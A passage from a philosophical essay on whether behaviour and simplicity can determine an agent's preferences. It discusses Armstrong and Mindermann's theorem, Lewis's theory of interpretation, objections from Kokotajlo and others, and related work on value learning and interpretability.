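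Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. To turn this measure into prior probabilities, an observer halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit in its shortest program.

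The length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for reading A and every rival takes a million symbols. To exclude such tricks, the paper requires a language that can express a few basic operations briefly:

- running a planner on a reward function to get a policy;
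- turning a policy into a planner that always outputs it, or into a reward function that pays 1 for following it;
- attaching a zero reward function to a planner, or attaching a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, to a reward function;
- reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function.

The reverse of a planner p, written −p, does with a reward function R what p would do with −R, so if p seeks reward, −p avoids it.

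These operations can turn any compatible pair into a pair like C, B or D, or into its reverse, as A turns into E. A language is c-reasonable if none of these four transformations lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits. Ordinary programming languages should be c-reasonable for a fairly small c. The greedy planner, for example, is just a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best.

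### The two proofs

Pairs like B, C and D are degenerate. An observer can build them mechanically from the policy π, and they aren't credible accounts of what the agent wants. Proposition 7 bounds the length of their shortest programs. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with π. We can run p on R to get π, and then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π. In a c-reasonable language this adds at most c bits, so the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for (p, R).

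Proposition 8 compares a pair (p, R) with its reverse, (−p, −R). If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel out, so the reversed pair is also compatible with π. Reversing a pair adds at most c bits to its shortest program, and the same is true of reversing it back, so the shortest programs for the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits. In the example, if the shortest program for reading A has 1,000 bits and c is 20, the shortest one for E has between 980 and 1,020.

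Both proofs are sound, but how much they show depends on c. Each bit of difference doubles the prior odds, so c bits allow odds of up to 2^c to 1. If c is 10, that is 1,024 to 1, and if c is 20, it is more than a million to 1. So a trivial difference in program length may be nearly decisive in the choice between two compatible pairs. In most uses of Occam's razor, enough data will outweigh the simplicity prior. Here, no amount of behaviour will shift the odds, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

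A referee made a similar point in NIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). In the submitted version, the number of pairs that counted as "among the simplest" grew exponentially with the constant c, and the referee asked for an upper bound on c. The final paper gives no such bound and requires only that c seem "intuitively low enough".

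Armstrong says that an observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs in the paper with a couple of bits of information, but that others almost as bad would take their place. For instance, one could apply reading C when the agent is calm, so that it wants nothing, and reading B when it is tired, so that it wants cake. Excluding these hybrids takes more information, and he expects that an observer who excluded them all would have specified the right pair by hand.

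Adding running time to the measure doesn't help much either. Reading C is nearly as fast as the policy, since its planner ignores rewards and runs the policy. Reading B looks slower, because the greedy planner checks every action and runs the policy again for each check. But if the planner can inspect the reward program, it can detect that the program only wraps the policy, and run the policy once. The same shortcut works for D.

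### Whether the argument proves too much

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objects that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann apply a planner to a reward function. One could instead propose that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is that exactly these events happen. This theory is barely more complex than the best ordinary one, because its law can contain the ordinary theory. It is useless for working out what would have happened if things had started differently, since it implies that the same events would have occurred anyway. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

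Armstrong answers that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. The equivalent for an agent is working out its policy. He accepts that simplicity can help with this, but dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. Kokotajlo replies that physicists would still want to separate laws from initial conditions even if they knew every event.

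They also disagree about the reversal of signs. Kokotajlo argues that any theory has a twin with two reversals that cancel out, so if we can't use simplicity to choose between A and E, we can't use it to choose between theories in any field. Armstrong answers that Occam's razor does work in other fields, which shows that this one is different. He doesn't explain the difference, but a good explanation is that the reversal has practical consequences here. If physicists swapped the names of positive and negative charge throughout their theories, only the notation would change, so they wouldn't need to choose between the two versions. If a helper swaps A for E, the agent gets cake instead of salad. Proposition 8 therefore matters for inferring preferences but doesn't undermine physics.

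Part of Kokotajlo's objection still holds. A pair can be within c bits of the simplest without being the simplest. If reading A is the simplest, an observer who always picks the simplest pair will pick A, however narrow the margin. Propositions 7 and 8 don't rule this out, so the claim that simplicity makes the observer choose wrongly needs a further premise.

### Whether the reasonable reading is more complex

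The premise is Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9, which states that for a human policy, a reasonable pair is not close to being the simplest. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative, because defining "reasonable" formally would nearly solve the problem.

They first point to the complexity of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their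 minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore seems to involve many choices that the policy doesn't settle. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour.

Kokotajlo replies that these arguments show only that a reasonable pair is complex. The policy is complex too, because a human brain produces it. The arguments would need to show that the reasonable pair is more complex than the simplest way of generating the policy, and the pair might itself be the simplest way. In the example, the shortest program for the agent's behaviour might be "prefer salad, and do the opposite when tired". Reading C would then have to contain that program plus a few extra symbols saying that the agent wants nothing. Kokotajlo doesn't believe that this holds for humans, but he thinks the paper gives little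 reason to reject it.

Armstrong's answer is that describing an agent's biases takes a lot of information. Given a planner and a reward function, we can calculate how much the agent loses through its mistakes in every situation. The degenerate pairs B and C imply that it never loses anything, and D implies that it loses the same amount every time. A reasonable pair gives an enormous, irregular list of losses. Since the pair determines both the policy and this list, its program must be at least about as long as the shortest program that generates both. The reasonable pair is therefore more complex than the degenerate ones unless there is a simple way to get the list from the policy, and nobody has found one.

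Kokotajlo thinks this begs the question, and his logic is sound. If the reasonable pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, then the list adds almost no complexity. The failure so far to find a simple route is only weak evidence that none exists, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity and nobody has ever had the complete policy of even one person to work from.

The variation in human judgement is a better argument for the conjecture, and counting the possible judgements strengthens it. Suppose sensible people disagree about 50 independent questions about whether something is a mistake. There are 2^50 possible sets of answers, each with its own pair. Fewer than 2^40 programs are shorter than 40 bits, so even when given the policy, such programs can specify fewer than one in a thousand of these pairs. Almost all the pairs that somebody might call reasonable are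 therefore appreciably more complex than the policy. This is not a proof, because the correct pair could be an exception, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

In a case Kokotajlo describes, simplicity seems a good guide to motives, but only if we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The person in the case professes to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and ineffectively. We could attribute a sincere desire to help and add a separate excuse for each failure, but it is simpler to suppose that the person wants to look generous, and many of us would believe it. Without the assumption, we would also have to consider that the person wants nothing, or that they long to be thought mean and keep failing.

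## What could fix an agent's preferences

The 2018 result does not refute Lewis, because he never held that behaviour and simplicity were enough to fix an agent's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer only the agent's behaviour, and they let any function from reward functions to policies count as a planner. Lewis gives his interpreters all the physical facts, and he accepts only interpretations that roughly fit common sense about belief and desire.

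Simplicity has only a small role in Lewis's 1974 list, where it applies to Karl's language and not to his desires. Lewis's later preference for natural contents does apply to desires, but naturalness is not the same as program length. A program that outputs 1 whenever a room contains an even number of atoms can be short, while one that outputs 1 whenever nobody in the room is in pain might be enormous, because it would have to recognize pain in a description of the atoms. Yet people in pain really do resemble one another, while rooms with an even number of atoms have little else in common.

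### Testing the five readings

Consider again the agent that picks salad when calm and cake when tired, and suppose for now that it knows which dish is which. Here is how the five readings fare if Rationalization demands the best act every time, and if it tolerates mistakes in one of the two moods:

| Reading | When the agent picks what it wants | No mistakes allowed | Mistakes allowed in one mood |
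|---|---|---|---|
| A: always wants salad | When calm | Fails | Passes |
| B: wants whatever it picks | Always | Passes | Passes |
| C: wants nothing | Every option ties for best | Passes | Passes |
| D: wants the reverse of every pick | Never | Fails | Fails |
| E: always wants cake | When tired | Fails | Passes |

Rationalization excludes D only because we supposed that the agent knows certain things. An agent that mistook every salad for a cake, and vice versa, would reliably get the dish it didn't want while doing what seemed best. Charity rules this out, since the agent has seen and tasted both dishes many times and ought to know the difference.

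C passes only because total indifference makes every act tie for best, and Lewis's informal demand for good reasons excludes it.

If the agent must strictly maximise, only B remains. Every policy has a reading like this, on which the agent never makes a mistake, so an interpreter who tries to minimise mistakes will always conclude that people want exactly what they get. Lewis avoids this by requiring only near-enough rationality, but that lets both A and E back in, since on each of them the agent makes mistakes in only one mood.

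Counting the mistakes doesn't help. If the agent is calm five days a week, A involves two mistakes a week and E involves five, so A looks better. But a nurse on night shifts might be tired five days a week and calm on the other two. The same count would imply that the nurse has always wanted cake, just because of the shifts.

To select A, interpreters also need the claim that tiredness, unlike calm, makes people worse at getting what they want. Charity can supply it. The interpreters know from their own lives what they choose when tired and what they think of those choices the next day, and under Charity they should expect Karl to be similar. This claim is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, since it concerns what counts as good judgement and no record of behaviour contains it. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, because the theorem applies to human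 observers as well as machines, yet people regularly agree about one another's wants and mistakes.

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that anyone who tried heroin might well go on to behave as if they wanted it. An observer could then conclude that everybody wants heroin and that those who avoid it are making a mistake. This conclusion has the same form as reading E. Most people reject it because they think addiction distorts what a person wants, which is again a judgement about which of a person's states to trust.

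But calm choices are not always the better guide to a person's preferences. Someone may eat salad for fear of what colleagues will say, and eat the cake they wanted only when they are too tired to care. Reading E is true of this person, while Reading B may be true of someone who simply finds cake comforting after a long day. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that a desire to eat that depends on hunger is hard to distinguish from a constant desire to eat when hungry. Likewise, a desire for cake that depends on tiredness is hard to distinguish from a constant desire to eat cake when tired.

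Suppose interpreters consider only A and E and set the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of A, and these odds match the real frequencies. Among 2,100 people who behave this way, they will interpret 2,000 correctly and 100 exactly backwards, and watching those 100 for longer won't reveal the error.

Interpreters who rely on charity are therefore most likely to misread people with unusual values. If a hermit fasts because he values hunger, interpreters who don't share that value may think he is unable to feed himself. The word "approximately" in Lewis's principle allows for some unusual values. But the more interpreters allow for the hermit's values, the less reason they have to reject odd readings of everyone else. To interpret both the hermit and everyone else better, they would need facts beyond behaviour.

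### Looking inside the agent

Lewis's interpreters have such facts. Suppose one part of the agent scores the dishes and another makes the choice. The facts support A if salad always scores higher and tiredness weakens the connection between the two parts. They support B if the scores swap when the agent is tired, and E if cake always scores higher but a third part holds the agent back when the agent is calm. The behaviour is the same in all three cases.

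Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and let Bob have the money, but she calls, so the better hand takes it.

She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both, provided that her beliefs differ too:

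| | What Alice wants | How she estimates her chance of winning | Her estimate | When she calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm I | To win the money | From the cards | High | If the estimate is above 0.5 |
| Algorithm II | To let Bob win | From Bob's behaviour | Low | If the estimate is below 0.5 |

An observer who could see which algorithm Alice is running would apparently know what she wants. If Alice is human, the observer could also learn a lot from what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that drawing conclusions from those occasions already requires normative assumptions.

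They add that the algorithms determine what Alice wants only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Algorithm II calculates a number from Bob's behaviour, and Alice calls if it is below 0.5. The programmer named this number "P_win". Suppose we remove the name and treat the number as Alice's estimate of her chance of losing. It is low when Bob plays confidently, so on this interpretation she thinks confident players are usually bluffing. She calls because she expects to win, and she wants the money after all. The same code is therefore compatible with opposite desires. Brains don't have labelled variables, so an observer of a real Alice would face this problem from the start.

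One might try to settle what the number means by checking what it correlates with. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two principles that many theories of mental content use. The information principle says that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The use principle says that its content depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. If confident opponents usually do have strong hands, the number is low when Alice is about to lose, so it carries information about her chance of winning, and she wants Bob. But Alice could have a false theory about bluffing, as plenty of poker players do. To rule this out, interpreters would have to rely on Charity again, by saying what she ought to have learned from the hands she has seen.

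More connections between an agent and its surroundings can narrow the possible interpretations of its mental states. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may only have registered a small dark thing, in which case it made no mistake. If it also needed to detect warmth before it snapped, "small dark thing" would no longer explain its behaviour. Petersen follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, rather than Lewis, in thinking that richer senses and more flexible behaviour make mental content more definite, though never perfectly so. He applies this idea to the values that machines learn.

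Chalmers makes the connection with Lewis explicit. He distinguishes three kinds of interpretation by the facts they start from:

- Behavioural interpretation starts from what a system does. Chalmers places Quine, Davidson and Dennett here.
- Physical interpretation starts from all the physical facts, as Lewis does.
- Computational interpretation starts from the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in, together with relevant facts about its environment.

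Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behavioural interpretation, while their poker example is a small exercise in computational interpretation. Chalmers observes that Lewis's problem is closer to a real-life task for AI systems than it was for Karl, because engineers can know a neural network's structure, weights and activity almost completely. He proposes that engineers build systems to log an AI's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time.

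Existing methods are better at identifying beliefs than goals. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's activity which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the network made moves that suited the altered board. They could train the probe because they knew where the tiles were. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them. To train a probe for what Alice wants, researchers would need examples in which they already knew what she wanted, so they would have to make the normative assumption when labelling them.

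### What stronger assumptions buy

Researchers can also assume more about how the agent chooses and prove what follows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what is good for them, such as a film viewer trying different genres, and compares two assumptions about the learner.

The weaker assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning its average loss per decision, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by copying its last choice in each situation, but can't learn much else. Suppose the learner eats salad at every meal. It loses nothing whether salad is worth 1 and cake 0, or both are worth 1/2. Any guess about the rewards is wrong by a fixed amount per meal in at least one of these cases, so the total error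 grows in proportion to the number of meals.

The stronger assumption is that the learner comes to choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the learner picks better options. Economists and computer scientists call this Boltzmann rationality. The learner's occasional worse choices now carry information. If it picks salad three times as often as cake, then

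R(salad) − R(cake) = ln(3)/β,

which is about 1.1 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner improves fast enough and keeps trying every option, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. They only conjecture similar results for some other measures of error.

These guarantees assume that the observer knows β and that β isn't negative. If β were −1, the observer would infer from the same meals that the agent prefers cake by 1.1. A negative β describes an agent that tends to pick worse options, so ruling it out excludes the reversed reading by assumption. The assumption also doesn't help with mistakes that depend on mood. An observer who treated calm and tired as separate situations would conclude that the agent wants salad in one and cake in the other, which is reading B.

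Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask instead how far past behaviour reveals what an AI system will do in new conditions. They assume that the system maximises expected utility, that it has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions, and that the observer can see the utility it is pursuing. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the AI's preference for the second treatment over the first could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Its past behaviour narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still doesn't show which treatment it will choose.

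They then drop the assumption that the observer can see the AI's real utility. Suppose that the AI pursues its own notion of health, and that whenever the measured outcome is good, there is at least a 90% chance that it is also good by that notion. The range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range goes back to between −1 and 1, and the record does nothing to narrow it. The observer must therefore largely know beforehand what the AI wants, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is trying to find that out.

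### Borrowing human judgement

People already make the required assumptions, so a machine might learn them from people. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests extracting these assumptions from humans instead of working them out from first principles. A commenter objects that the procedure people use to infer preferences cannot be identified any more than the preferences themselves can. The objection holds if the machine has only behaviour to go on. But its designers already use the procedure themselves, and they can tell the machine which examples to treat as mistakes.

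In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, designers label a few cases, such as one showing that an irrelevant number affected what somebody would pay, and add the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. The machine can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain an enormous amount of information about what people want and what mistakes they make. Without the labels, this writing is just more behaviour. The machine could predict every word and still conclude that people are always rational and that their confessions of weakness are strategic.

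In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the labels aren't enough, because wants and mistakes don't form two distinct groups. He argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste, and much less like other biases, such as hindsight bias. The machine would sort the labelled cases correctly but get unfamiliar ones wrong. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help an image-recognition system that had too few examples showing where one category ends and another begins.

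A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since different biases affect each. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the tired agent eats cake but disapproves of having done so, this seems to favour reading A. This evidence is useful only if we assume that the agent's wants stay the same between acting and approving. The person who eats salad because they fear their colleagues' remarks may disapprove of the cake out of the same fear.

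Language models trained on human writing and human ratings make the optimistic scenario more plausible than it was in 2020. Given a story about a dieter who eats cake late at night and regrets it, they can give the usual verdict that it was a lapse. People constantly make such judgements in the text and ratings that the models learn from. This training supplies the missing assumption, so the models' success does not contradict the theorem. The designers still have to decide that a helper should be guided by these verdicts. Where people disagree, as they do about the Allais paradox, the designers will have to choose a side or let the training data determine it. A model that gives the usual verdict in familiar cases may also go wrong in strange ones, as in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario.

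### Fact or stance

Lewis and Armstrong could agree that interpreters need human assumptions and still disagree about the status of those assumptions. For Lewis, they are part of the concepts of belief and desire, so an interpretation that violates them isn't about desire. Chalmers takes a similar view of one of them. He finds it plausible that part of what it is to believe and desire is to act in ways one believes will bring about what one desires.

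Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's having certain preferences is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose and "is not a fact about the world". He borrows the idea from Dennett, who described treating an object as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what would satisfy the agent. He thinks adopting this stance feels like plain observation because evolution gave people a capacity for empathy that makes them interpret one another in much the same way. He says a superintelligent machine without this capacity might predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

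A reader called Veedrac objects that people prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We can choose whether a scale gives hotter things higher or lower numbers, but that choice doesn't affect which things are hotter. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to have preferences by our own standards.

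Readings A and E differ on which meal the agent would rather have, so they are not the same facts on different scales, and the comparison with temperature doesn't refute the theorem. But Veedrac is right that the theorem doesn't establish Armstrong's view. It shows only that behaviour and simplicity don't determine which reading is correct. The agent's feelings and the workings of its brain might.

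Armstrong and Mindermann also present their result as an instance of David Hume's principle that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. This conflates the question of what people want with the question of whether a helper ought to give it to them. Only the second is about what ought to be for Lewis, who treats what people want as a question about what is, although answering it takes a standard of good judgement.

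Lewis could say that a machine that described people as fully rational would be using "want" to mean something other than wanting. Armstrong could reply that no fact about the world requires the machine to use our concept of wanting. Both may be right. If so, a machine meant to help people needs our concept, even if other concepts also fit their behaviour.

The disagreement matters more where common sense gives no answer. Suppose that interpretations A and B satisfy every constraint equally well. Lewis would then say that the agent's wants are partly indeterminate. He says we can ascribe only what the tied interpretations agree on or, "more daringly", everything that any of them ascribes. Under the cautious rule, the agent wants salad when it is calm, and there is no fact about which dish it prefers when it is tired. Under the daring rule, it prefers each dish to the other when it is tired,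 so the rule doesn't settle which one to serve. Someone who shares Armstrong's view would say that the helper's designers must choose an interpretation, and that they were already choosing one when they trusted the agent's calm judgement.
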